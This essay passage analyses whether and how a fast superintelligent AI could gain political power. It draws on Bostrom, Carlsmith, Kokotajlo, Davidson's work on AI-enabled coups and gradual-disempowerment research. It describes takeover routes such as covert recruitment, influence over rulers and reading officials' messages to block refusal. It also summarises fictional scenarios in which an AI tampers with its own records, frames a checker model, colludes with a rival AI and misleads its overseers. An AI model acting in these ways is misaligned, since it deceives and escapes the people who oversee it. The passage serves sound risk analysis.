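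If intelligence is defined more narrowly, as skill at abstract reasoning, Patel argues that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. He suspects that extreme power may be even less closely related to this skill than to height. In his view, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. A president's orders have force because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. A minister's instructions may get lost in the department, whereas a Go player's moves always take effect.

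Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him and built an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everybody else through ordinary capitalism, and he finds this a better model than a single AI that outthinks everyone.

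The evidence about countries is weaker than it looks. Averaging over millions of people removes most individual luck, so national averages tend to correlate more strongly than individual figures do, even if nobody's intelligence helps anybody else. Rich countries also have better schools and health care, which raise test scores. But the point about authority doesn't depend on these figures.

Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. He doubts only that training AI on valuable tasks like coding, the current way of making it smarter, does much to produce those skills. Training a model on negotiations and election campaigns might do more to produce them.

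In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives playful examples of intelligence that doesn't lead to power. Stephen Hawking, he says, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein was strong enough to try force, but his intelligence would hardly have helped. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to kill emus, but the emus scattered and the soldiers failed. Cegłowski's old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, spent his time playing World of Warcraft.

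The roommate lacks ambition, so that example doesn't show whether an ambitious AI would succeed. Cats are a poor comparison for voters because they can't follow an argument, whereas AI is already more persuasive than experts in typed conversation. People also get cats into carriers every day, usually with food or a towel. The emu example is more useful. The soldiers failed in 1932, but two years later farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties for dead emus in six months. Paying many people to help worked better than the army's plan, which fits Patel's view of where power comes from.

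In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, Gray (2017) reads the talk as a call to doubt the standard assumptions about AI risk, and to doubt the extreme conclusions even more. The examples show that a cleverer party can lose, which justifies some doubt about the assumptions, but they aren't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

### What a weak correlation can hide

Several readers objected that Patel compares people only with one another. The gap in intelligence between a person and a superintelligence is much larger than the gaps between people, so comparing people with lions might be more informative. One reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a good deal, even though the most intelligent person rarely wins.

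Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor guide to who plays best, but only because nearly all of them are tall. If *r* is the correlation across the full range of ability, and a narrower group has a fraction *u* of the full spread, the correlation within the narrower group is:

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose ability and power have a correlation of 0.5 across the full range of ability, and we study a group with 30 per cent of the full spread. The formula gives a correlation within the group of (0.5 × 0.3) / √(0.75 + 0.0225) = 0.15 / 0.88, or about 0.17.

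An extra unit of ability adds the same amount of power in the narrow group as in the wide one. But members of the narrow group differ less in ability and just as much in luck, charm, family and ambition, so ability explains only 3 per cent of the variation in their power, compared with 25 per cent (0.5²) across the full range. Somebody who studied only the narrow group could easily conclude that ability hardly matters.

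Even across the full range, a correlation of 0.5 wouldn't mean that the cleverest people were in charge. If intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, someone more powerful than all but one person in a million would on average be cleverer than about 99 per cent of people. In a country of 50 million, more than 400,000 people would be cleverer than that. So Patel's observation about presidents and physicists is what we should expect if intelligence strongly influences power but other things do too.

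The statistics don't support reversing the calculation to predict how powerful a superintelligence would be. If the straight line continued, an AI ten standard deviations above the average person in ability would be five standard deviations above average in power. But the formula assumes that the same line holds throughout the range, and nobody has observed the range beyond people. The line might flatten because political plans can only be improved so far, or steepen because a much cleverer mind finds options that no human has considered.

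The people in the sample also share advantages that an AI lacks. Nearly all adults can vote, own property, sign a contract and stand for some office, so these rights explain little of the difference in power among citizens, but they could explain much of the difference between a citizen and an AI.

Comparisons between species have the same weakness. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discusses the argument that people control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent. He calls this suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also depends on culture and technology that people built together over many generations.

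### Copies, firms and outthinking

Another reply to Patel is that a copied AI is already an organisation. It can start another copy of itself whenever it needs help, while a clever human has to win other people's cooperation. A reader who answered Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people. According to *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, Bostrom also suggests that digital agents would have lower transaction costs (the trouble of bargaining with and checking on one another), so firms or even nations of machines could grow far larger than human ones.

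A superintelligence could overcome some of the limits of a single mind by running copies of itself. Copies could replace the researchers, speechwriters and analysts that a political party employs, and they might waste less time on office rivalries. But they can't replace the people whose agreement a party needs. If a party's 100,000 members elect its leader, even a million copies of an AI would have no votes. Copies also share a reputation. If one lies to a minister, the minister has reason to distrust them all, and can't just switch to another copy as they could to another human adviser.

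Carlsmith adds that an AI can outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin without outperforming the best human organisations, which have good technology of their own, possibly including other AI systems.

Some readers also questioned Patel's distinction between outcompeting people and outthinking them. Amazon outcompetes other shops partly because it thinks hard about its supply chain, the goods it stocks and the land it buys. If automated firms win the same way, they outthink their rivals, and thinking faster would presumably help.

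A firm that outthinks its competitors gains customers and money, but it still has to convert these into political power. Customers choose a shop for its prices and delivery times without agreeing to obey it. The two models also differ in who ends up with power. If many automated firms with different owners take over the economy, the owners may become very influential while disagreeing about most things, whereas if one AI outthinks everyone, a single set of goals guides the decisions.

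### Bostrom and Carlsmith on gaining power

The fullest accounts of how an AI could gain power identify specific abilities it could use. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six tasks: improving its own intelligence, making strategy, social manipulation, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth. He says a system that excelled at one of them would have a "superpower". Social manipulation means understanding people's psychology well enough to persuade them. Bostrom expects that an AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, and persuade states and organisations to adopt its policies.

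This partly answers Patel, because Bostrom's superintelligence excels at dealing with people as well as at physics. The answer doesn't show how much of that skill would come from thinking faster. Persuading a state also differs from persuading a keeper, who can open the door alone, because a state adopts a policy only when many people with different interests go along with it.

Carlsmith draws on Bostrom's list but is more careful about its limits. He considers systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as political strategy and persuasion. Such systems might gain money, human workers, computing power or control of automated equipment. They might also gain what he calls social influence, by steering public debate, lobbying, capturing regulators, backing candidates or spreading mistrust so that institutions respond badly.

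He presents these as illustrations and says that the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it is "non-trivial". An AI skilled at hacking, for example, has to beat the defences of its own time, which may be much better than today's. People may also learn from each failure and respond with recalls, laws or international agreements, just as accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

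Carlsmith's estimates reflect this caution. In 2021 he estimated that if AI systems sought power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage, there was only a 40 per cent chance that they would go on to permanently disempower practically all of humanity. Combined with his other premises, this gave about a 5 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In 2022 he raised that figure to more than 10 per cent.

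### Three conquests

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already examined Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Spanish conquistadors in more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020). He argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it knows little about the region beforehand and its technology and cunning are better than its opponents', "but not *that* much better".

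| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico | Francisco Pizarro, Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main campaign | 1519–1521 | From 1532 | 1506–1513 |
| European troops | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | An empire of several million | A much larger empire | Rich states, some with more cannons than he had |
| Local help | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors by the end | Inca generals and puppet rulers | Local allies in many of his wars |
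| Disease | Smallpox, during the war | An epidemic before he arrived | No important part |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled the capital, Tenochtitlan, through him. Pizarro promised the Inca emperor a peaceful meeting, then ambushed and captured him there. Afonso seized ports so that Portugal could control the trade between them. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed this plan by 1513, but that overstates his success, since his attack on Aden failed that year.

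Kokotajlo's essay attributes these victories to technology combined with skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror offers people a leader they can all expect one another to follow, wins a battle and uses the new allies in the next one.

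Kokotajlo and Patel both think that power depends on getting many people to cooperate, but they disagree about whether a small advantage in cunning is enough to achieve that.

### Allies, disease and existing divisions

Historians have given the conquerors' cunning much less credit. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that native and black allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, and that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. By Kokotajlo's own figures, only about 1,000 of Cortés's roughly 100,000 troops in the final assault on Tenochtitlan were Spaniards. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about the same size, which makes the victory look much less surprising.

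SuperSummary's guide to the book lists epidemic disease first among Restall's five explanations for the outcome, and also describes disunity among native peoples. An article by ICT, a Native American news organisation, adds Spanish steel. According to the article, Restall rejects the story that the Aztecs were simply outwitted, since they were skilled diplomats themselves.

Smallpox reached Peru before Pizarro did. It killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac, and by 1532 the empire was in a succession crisis, according to lecture notes from the University of Warwick. The same notes describe how the Spaniards in Mexico took over the tribute systems and trade networks that the Aztecs had built. Much of the old government kept working under the Spaniards, so they did not have to persuade millions of people to accept a new kind of government.

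Kokotajlo debated the importance of disease with several readers, including Matthew Barnett. Kokotajlo argued roughly that if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 per cent, a force that seemed to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size had really beaten one 1,000 times its size, which would still be remarkable. Barnett replied that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by far more than 90 per cent. Kokotajlo later suggested that the death toll by the time of the conquests was nearer 50 per cent. He also pointed out that Cortés had won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, and that disease didn't help Afonso. At one point he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but removed that limit after reading three long history books.

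I think the limit should have stayed. Cortés and Pizarro both found large groups who already wanted to overthrow or replace the ruler, and disease made both empires easier to defeat. Afonso is a better example of success without an epidemic, but he had the support of a state and took ports rather than whole empires.

### How much was speed?

These men thought about as fast as their opponents. Surprise helped them, especially when Pizarro seized the emperor before the imperial army could react, but that advantage came from acting first on a plan his opponents hadn't expected.

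Technology clearly helped the Spaniards, but it didn't make them invincible. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good. Swords, horses and ships probably helped more than guns did.

The best evidence on the role of politics comes from Cortés's defeat in the summer of 1520. He had Spanish steel, horses and cannons, and soldiers he had won over from a force sent to arrest him, but the people of Tenochtitlan rebelled and drove him out with heavy losses. A year later he came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and a huge army of allies, and won. Weapons and cunning alone had not been enough the first time, though we can't attribute the whole difference to the allies, because smallpox had struck in between and Cortés had built boats to attack the island city.

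Cortés's defeat also shows how weak authority can be when it is exercised through another ruler. He had something like grade 3 control while he held the emperor, but he lost it when the people of the city stopped obeying the emperor.

Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' cunning to experience. The Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might substitute for experience. That is the least certain step in his argument, because experience includes finding out how people respond, which an AI may not learn by thinking longer. A language model has at least been trained on accounts of thousands of past campaigns, but its opponents will know much more about AI than the Incas knew about Spain.

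Kokotajlo makes in passing what may be the most useful comparison for politics. He imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between people and robots. The people with advisers win, until the advisers are the real rulers. Similarly, the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's main allies, probably thought they were using him against their old enemy. Afterwards the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

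### Four routes from a plan to a decision

An AI with a good plan but no political office has several ways to get people to carry out the plan. Each requires someone's consent, and how much control the AI gets depends largely on how easily that person can withdraw it.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | How they can withdraw it | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning and spending money | Customers, banks and whoever takes the money | Buy elsewhere, freeze the account, return the money | 1, sometimes 2 |
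| Hiring people | Each worker | Resign, strike or tell a journalist | 1 or 2 |
| Advising a ruler | The ruler, and those who obey the ruler | Dismiss the adviser, disobey or remove the ruler | 3 |
| Holding a delegated post | Those who created the post, and the staff | Repeal the law, cut the budget, ignore the decisions | 3 |

#### Money

Carlsmith expects that an AI could make money by investing, selling products and services, stealing, or gaining influence over rich people. Speed would help with some of this, as it does in share trading. But an AI can't normally own a bank account in its own name, so it needs a person or company to hold the money, or has to hide who really owns it. A suspicious bank can freeze the account in a few minutes.

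Money also buys less political power than people often assume. In the 2020 Democratic primaries, Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money in a little over three months and won only American Samoa. Money tends to work better on questions that few voters follow, such as a technical tax rule. A rich AI that employed good lobbyists might get its way on most such questions, which would be grade 2 in a narrow field.

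#### Hired people

An AI with money can pay people to do what it can't do itself. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) think that an AI that had escaped human control would need people as long as robots were too clumsy or too rare to replace them. It could pay individuals and companies, many of which might never learn who was employing them. Carlsmith adds that it could also get people to work for it through promises, persuasion, threats and blackmail.

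Turning intelligence into political power takes time. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, argues that an AI with large ambitions would have to train employees, hire lawyers, get permits, sign contracts and lobby governments. It would have to obey the law until it was strong enough to defy governments. A reader replied that an AI with self-replicating machines could build weapons in days without needing lawyers. That may be so, but the AI would then be using force instead of politics.

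A secret plan becomes harder to keep as more people join it. Suppose each recruit has a 2 per cent chance of revealing the plan in a year. With 10 recruits, the plan has an 82 per cent chance of staying secret for the year (0.98¹⁰). With 50 recruits the chance falls to 36 per cent, and with 200 it is below 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise that an AI risks leaking part of its plan whenever it approaches somebody. They suggest that it could first build trust, or merely nudge a person who is already choosing between two actions. It could also give each worker a harmless-looking task. These methods reduce the risk, but they limit what the AI can ask of anyone.

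#### A ruler's adviser

An adviser to a powerful ruler has far fewer people to persuade. Bengio and colleagues argue that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leaders is enough, because they influence everybody below them. An AI might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that serve the AI's goals. Its speed would also matter more, because it would spend less time waiting for people to agree.

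Influence over a ruler isn't always enough to control a country's politics, because subordinates don't always do what the ruler wants. If an order passes through four levels of officials and each level carries out 90 per cent of what it receives, about 66 per cent of the order is carried out (0.9⁴). Rulers also depend on generals, police chiefs and rich supporters, who may resent a favoured adviser. Grigori Rasputin had great influence over the Russian imperial family and the choice of ministers, but a group of aristocrats murdered him in December 1916. The tsar abdicated less than three months later.

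An AI is harder to murder than a human adviser, but a rival at court can cut off its access or persuade the ruler that it is disloyal. The ruler can also consult a second AI. An AI adviser is safest when its advice is so useful that the ruler would be much worse off without it. Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining chimpanzees that are cleverer than people and willing to work for rewards. If they could help a candidate win a Senate race, some candidates would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would lose.

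That makes the adviser's position fairly secure, but the AI still has only grade 3 control, which lasts as long as the ruler stays in power and keeps listening.

#### A delegated post

People can also give an AI authority directly. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister for public procurement, which covers what the state buys from private companies. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so all of its power came from his, and a later government could end the arrangement.

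An AI that holds a delegated post doesn't have to persuade anyone of each decision, because officials carry out decisions that come from the proper office. Its speed is also more useful, because it can act without waiting for someone to read a memo. Whoever holds such a post can influence thousands of routine decisions and the choices that come before a vote, such as which bids qualify or which amendments conflict. The post has legal limits, though. A procurement system can favour one company over another, but it can't change the election date, and a court can overturn its decisions.

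### Withdrawing consent

None of these four routes reaches grade 4 by itself. To reach it, an AI would need a way to do without people's cooperation or to stop them from withdrawing it.

Automation could let a superintelligence govern with fewer people, leaving fewer who could bring it down by refusing to work. Carlsmith notes that automated factories, weapons and power grids would be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human workers. Generals and soldiers may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with armed drones would remove that obstacle.

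An AI might also keep control because nobody dares to be the first to refuse. Suppose 90 of a government's 100 senior officials want to stop following the AI's instructions, but each will refuse only if at least 20 others do. Nobody goes first, so all 100 obey. If 21 of the 90 could meet in private and agree to refuse together, the other 69 would follow. An AI that read their messages could prevent that meeting, and it would need only a modest speed advantage to read them all.

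Such control can look permanent and then end very quickly. On 21 December 1989, some of the crowd at a speech in Bucharest began to boo the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and everyone else could hear that they weren't alone. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. A secret ballot lets people remove a ruler with much less danger, because everyone can reject him on the same day and nobody has to go first.

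## When rivals have fast AI too, and when people hand decisions over

A party that faces a fast AI can get one of its own. The fifth premise of the argument from speed is that the party won't do this, or that its AI will be much slower. If that premise is false, most of the advantage of speed disappears, because a party's chance of winning depends on how fast it thinks compared with its opponents, not compared with an unaided person.

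Suppose one party's AI thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and its rival's AI thinks 500 times faster. Over the 60-hour weekend before a Monday vote, the faster AI gets 30 working years of thought and the slower one gets 15. Either would leave a staffer with 25 hours far behind, but they differ from each other by a factor of only 2. If politics rewarded thought as computer chess does, with about 50 Elo points for every doubling, the faster party's lead would be:

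lead = 50 × log₂(own speed ratio / rival's speed ratio)

The ratio of 1,000 gives a lead of about 500 points and an expected score of 95 per cent against an equally good but unaided person, but 50 points and 57 per cent against the rival. Ratios of 10 and 5, or of a million and 500,000, would also give 57 per cent.

Even that small lead disappears once both AIs have done all the useful thinking. On the bill with 80 hours of useful work, one AI finishes in about five minutes and the other in about ten, and a five-minute difference hardly ever matters in a legislature.

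Today's speed gaps are larger than a factor of 2, but rivals can close them by paying for faster service. OpenAI's Ultrafast service runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than Standard. By the same formula, a 14-fold speed advantage would give an expected score of 75 per cent against a rival using the same model on Standard.

Rivals' AIs may differ more in how well they think than in how fast. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI, so that a campaign or lobbying firm with the best system beats rivals with a stronger case or more talented advocates. But every persuader in their experiments argued for the same side of each proposal, so the results don't show how far two equally good AIs arguing opposite sides would cancel each other out.

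### Two AIs that nobody can check

An equally fast AI protects a party only if the party can tell whose side the AI is on. If two parties let their AIs settle the details of a bill overnight, taking turns to write at 750 tokens a second, the AIs would exchange about 24 million words in twelve hours. A person would need nearly ten months of full-time work to read them. The party leaders would have to rely on a summary, which one of the AIs would probably write.

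People could ask another AI to check the result. If each checker misses a harmful clause one time in ten, two independent checkers both miss it one time in a hundred. But if similar training makes both checkers miss the same clauses, a harmful clause still gets through one time in ten.

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario by a writer working with the AI Futures Project, explores how rivalry between AIs could fail to protect people. Three American companies are within a month of one another in AI development, and a Chinese company is more than six months behind. The leading American model, Agent-4, has goals its makers didn't intend. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and the Chinese company's own AI then joins forces with Agent-4 against both AIs' owners.

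The US government orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model to test each other. The competitor's model becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on the other model. Human scientists can't work out which to believe. The White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway, judging that it is probably untrustworthy, but copies already exist elsewhere.

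The story shows one way that two AIs might cooperate, but gives no reason to think that they usually would. One reader objected that it never explains when control of the resources the AIs trade passes from the companies to the AIs. Another answered that this would happen once an AI had enough military power to stop anyone from taking the resources back. Until then, an alliance of AIs would depend on the people who pay for their chips and electricity.

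AIs on opposite sides could also be loyal to the same company that made them. If the government and the opposition both use that company's AIs for advice, its owners may be able to influence both. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies. People would lose practice in thinking critically, and the owners would gain influence without winning any office.

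### How far behind the rivals are

In 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months. Such a lag limits how long anyone can keep a given ability to themselves, but the estimates don't measure how much political advantage the leader has in the meantime.

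A three-month lead gives no advantage in work that both the old and the new model can do well. In work that only the new model can do, the advantage depends on how long the contest lasts. The EU's Digital Omnibus took 222 days, so a side three months behind in November would have had its opponent's November model by February, well before the final deal. The opponent would have a newer model by then, but the lagging side could still use the older one to find flaws and prepare replies. In the last month of an election campaign, the lagging side would have no time to catch up. A six-week seizure of power would also be over before anyone matched the AI behind it.

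A short lag could matter more if progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, gives a simple model of two growing economies. If each grows as eᵗ and the leader is one unit of time ahead, the leader's economy is always 2.7 times as large. If growth itself accelerates, as e to the power t², the ratio becomes:

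e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

That is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2, although the leader is still only one unit of time ahead. The same would be true of AI systems if each generation sped up work on the next, but it is uncertain whether it would. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks there is about a 50% chance that improvement in software alone could keep accelerating.

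The lag in access to fast AI may also be longer than the lag in open models. A party can download a large open model for free, but running it at the highest speeds requires special hardware or a company willing to rent that hardware out. For now, anyone with a modest budget can rent fast models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but the newest models are harder to get. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that Anthropic had shared Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, mainly with American companies. To his knowledge, the US government was the only government with direct access.

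He expects companies to have another reason to hold back their best systems, since they can use them to build better ones. A few hundred or a few thousand people might then control a technology that everyone else knew little about. Comparing released models would not reveal this gap.

### A small group with exclusive use

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and his co-authors describe what such a group could do. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. Three features of advanced AI would help the plotters.

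The most important of these is obedience. If a president orders illegal surveillance, officials may question the order or carry it out very slowly, but AI could be built to follow instructions without question. In the earlier example, only 66 per cent of an order was carried out after it passed through four levels of officials, whereas four levels of obedient AI would carry out all of it.

An AI could also have a secret loyalty, pretending to serve the law while working for one person. The head of an AI company might instruct its AI to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Researchers have built small demonstrations of models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive several generations and careful military testing.

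Finally, the group might have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The group might not need to control a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

Davidson and his co-authors think an AI acting for itself could gain power in much the same ways. But the two cases depend on the five premises in different ways.

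| Premise | A small group using AI | An AI acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Much faster in series | Helpful, but many obedient copies may be enough | Helpful, especially for hiding its plans from people |
| 2. Politics rewards thought between moves | Less important, since the group can give orders | More important, since it has no office to start from |
| 3. Enough information | Insiders already attend the meetings and read the reports | It needs access to people, messages or records |
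| 4. Thinking becomes influence | Soldiers, staff and banks already accept the group's instructions | It must persuade, pay, deceive or break in |
| 5. Opponents not equally fast | Others must lack comparable AI | Rival AIs must be weaker, or take its side |

Borrowed authority makes the group's task easier mainly because its early steps look normal. A defence minister can order new drones and decide who commands them. If an AI without an office tried to buy the same drones, somebody would ask who had authorised it. In a story that accompanies the report, the US government puts a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves in charge of its AI programme and gives him very broad authority. He makes the country's military AI secretly loyal to himself only after he has this authority. An AI acting for itself would have to obtain that authority on its own.

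The plotters would still have to trust their AI. One commenter on the report pointed out that a coup leader couldn't easily use people to supervise the AI, because most people would oppose the coup. An AI with its own goals could then help the leader into office and keep the real power for itself. It might leave the leader in place for a while because other governments would rather deal with a person. Kokotajlo's imagined AI advisers gain power in the same way.

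This argument depends little on serial speed. A million AI soldiers and clerks that never refuse an order would threaten a democracy even if each thought at a human pace. Davidson therefore wants governments to ensure that any AI replacing officials can refuse some instructions, and companies to disclose far more about how they train and test their systems. The report admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power.

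### When events outrun institutions

People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate the effect on politics by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to an ultimatum.

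If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner, but people wouldn't think or learn any faster. The paper suggests imagining a century of ordinary length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official timetables would fall behind too. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce an advisory meeting at least 15 days ahead, and it held the one on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. If events moved ten times faster, 15 days would bring as many developments as 150 do now.

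Parliament would sit no more often than before, but it would have ten times as much new technology to deal with at each sitting. The argument depends on technology moving that fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower where it needs expensive or lengthy experiments, as with new drugs. A technology that needs official approval also can't spread much faster than officials approve it. The danger is greatest with things that spread without permission, such as software.

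Davidson sees two ways for democracies to keep up. One is to give a single leader more power to act quickly, which he considers extremely dangerous. He prefers the other, building AI into democratic institutions. For example, Britain and Germany could each explain their needs to an AI, and the two AIs could explore thousands of possible arms agreements and propose one within a day. The human leaders would still make the final decision. But if they can't tell whether a better deal was available, they may have little choice except to accept the one proposed.

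### Losing control without a contest

A steady loss of influence through many sensible decisions is the subject of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. AI could weaken both reasons without any system plotting to gain power. For government, the process would go roughly like this:

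1. An AI does part of an office's work faster or more cheaply than its staff, so the office starts using it.
2. States that insist on human work fear falling behind in defence, trade or diplomacy, so they delegate more.
3. Fewer people learn the work, because they expect machines to do it.
4. Politicians still vote and sign, but they ask the AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.
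5. Oversight boards can no longer follow the work, except with the help of more AI.
6. AI produces more of the tax revenue and does more of the policing, so the state has less need to keep its citizens satisfied.
7. People who want to reverse the arrangement no longer have the skills or the leverage to do so.

Competition makes the early steps hard to refuse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this pressure in the military. A commander who keeps people in charge of weapons when an enemy's AI reacts faster may look irresponsible, even though each decision to hand control to AI makes it harder for anyone to supervise the fighting.

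Speed also weakens supervision in ordinary offices. An official who checks 40 decisions in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If an AI starts producing 4,000 a day, the official has about seven seconds for each and can do little more than approve them.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues looked at experienced doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28 per cent before it was introduced to 22 per cent afterwards. The fall took only a few months, but the study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of it.

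*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this reasoning to argue that institutions that see human judgement as a harmful delay will use less of it, people will get worse at it for lack of practice, and eventually nobody will be able to challenge the AI's decisions. Each step is plausible, but the paper's conclusion that the loss becomes irreversible assumes that nobody retrains people or slows the process.

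The evidence for the sixth step comes mainly from states that depend on oil revenue. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many have been less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive when a government has less need of its citizens' taxes.

### Advisers nobody can follow

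AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes a much faster version of the process. An American company relies on an AI called Agent-4 for its research and its computer security. Later in the scenario, 300,000 copies work at 60 times human speed, so each does about five working years of thinking in a week. The company's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against it and asks a committee of managers and government officials to stop using the AI.

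The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. When people later ask Agent-4 about its research, it claims the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. Its successor, Agent-5, advises the officials who are supposed to oversee it, and they come to depend on its advice.

The committee can refuse until quite late in the story, and two changed votes would have reversed its decision. The scenario has a second ending, starting from the same vote, in which people slow down and stay in control. It compares guessing the AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, so it can't show how likely either ending is. It does show how a small lead can become an argument against checking anything. The competitor was two months behind, so the company could have paused for three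 weeks and stayed ahead, unless the competitor sped up.

### What governments have delegated so far

The delegation governments have disclosed is far more limited. The US Department of Transportation has planned to draft rules with AI, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he quite often used AI tools to get a second opinion. In each case, people could have stopped using the AI the next day.

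The worst failures have involved much simpler software. From 2015, an Australian scheme called Robodebt compared people's benefits with their average income over a year and demanded money back. The sums were often wrong because many people had earned their income in only part of the year. The scheme unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. This took no intelligence and little speed, because officials let the scheme issue demands that nobody had checked.

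### Reasons people might keep control

Robodebt also shows the law working, though slowly. Welfare recipients challenged their debts in court, and in 2019, after the scheme had run for about four years, the government conceded that the method was unlawful. It later repaid the money. A court can ask who made a decision and on what authority, and blaming the computer is a poor answer. But a faster system could do more damage before the first judgment, and citizens who can't understand how it reached a decision would find that decision harder to challenge.

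Professionals often ignore machines that are supposed to guide them. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a computed risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Such resistance slows delegation whether or not the machine is right, but professionals can't resist this way if the government replaces them with machines.

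Organised opposition could matter more than either. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which hardly fits the history of technology. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, and countries to diverge.

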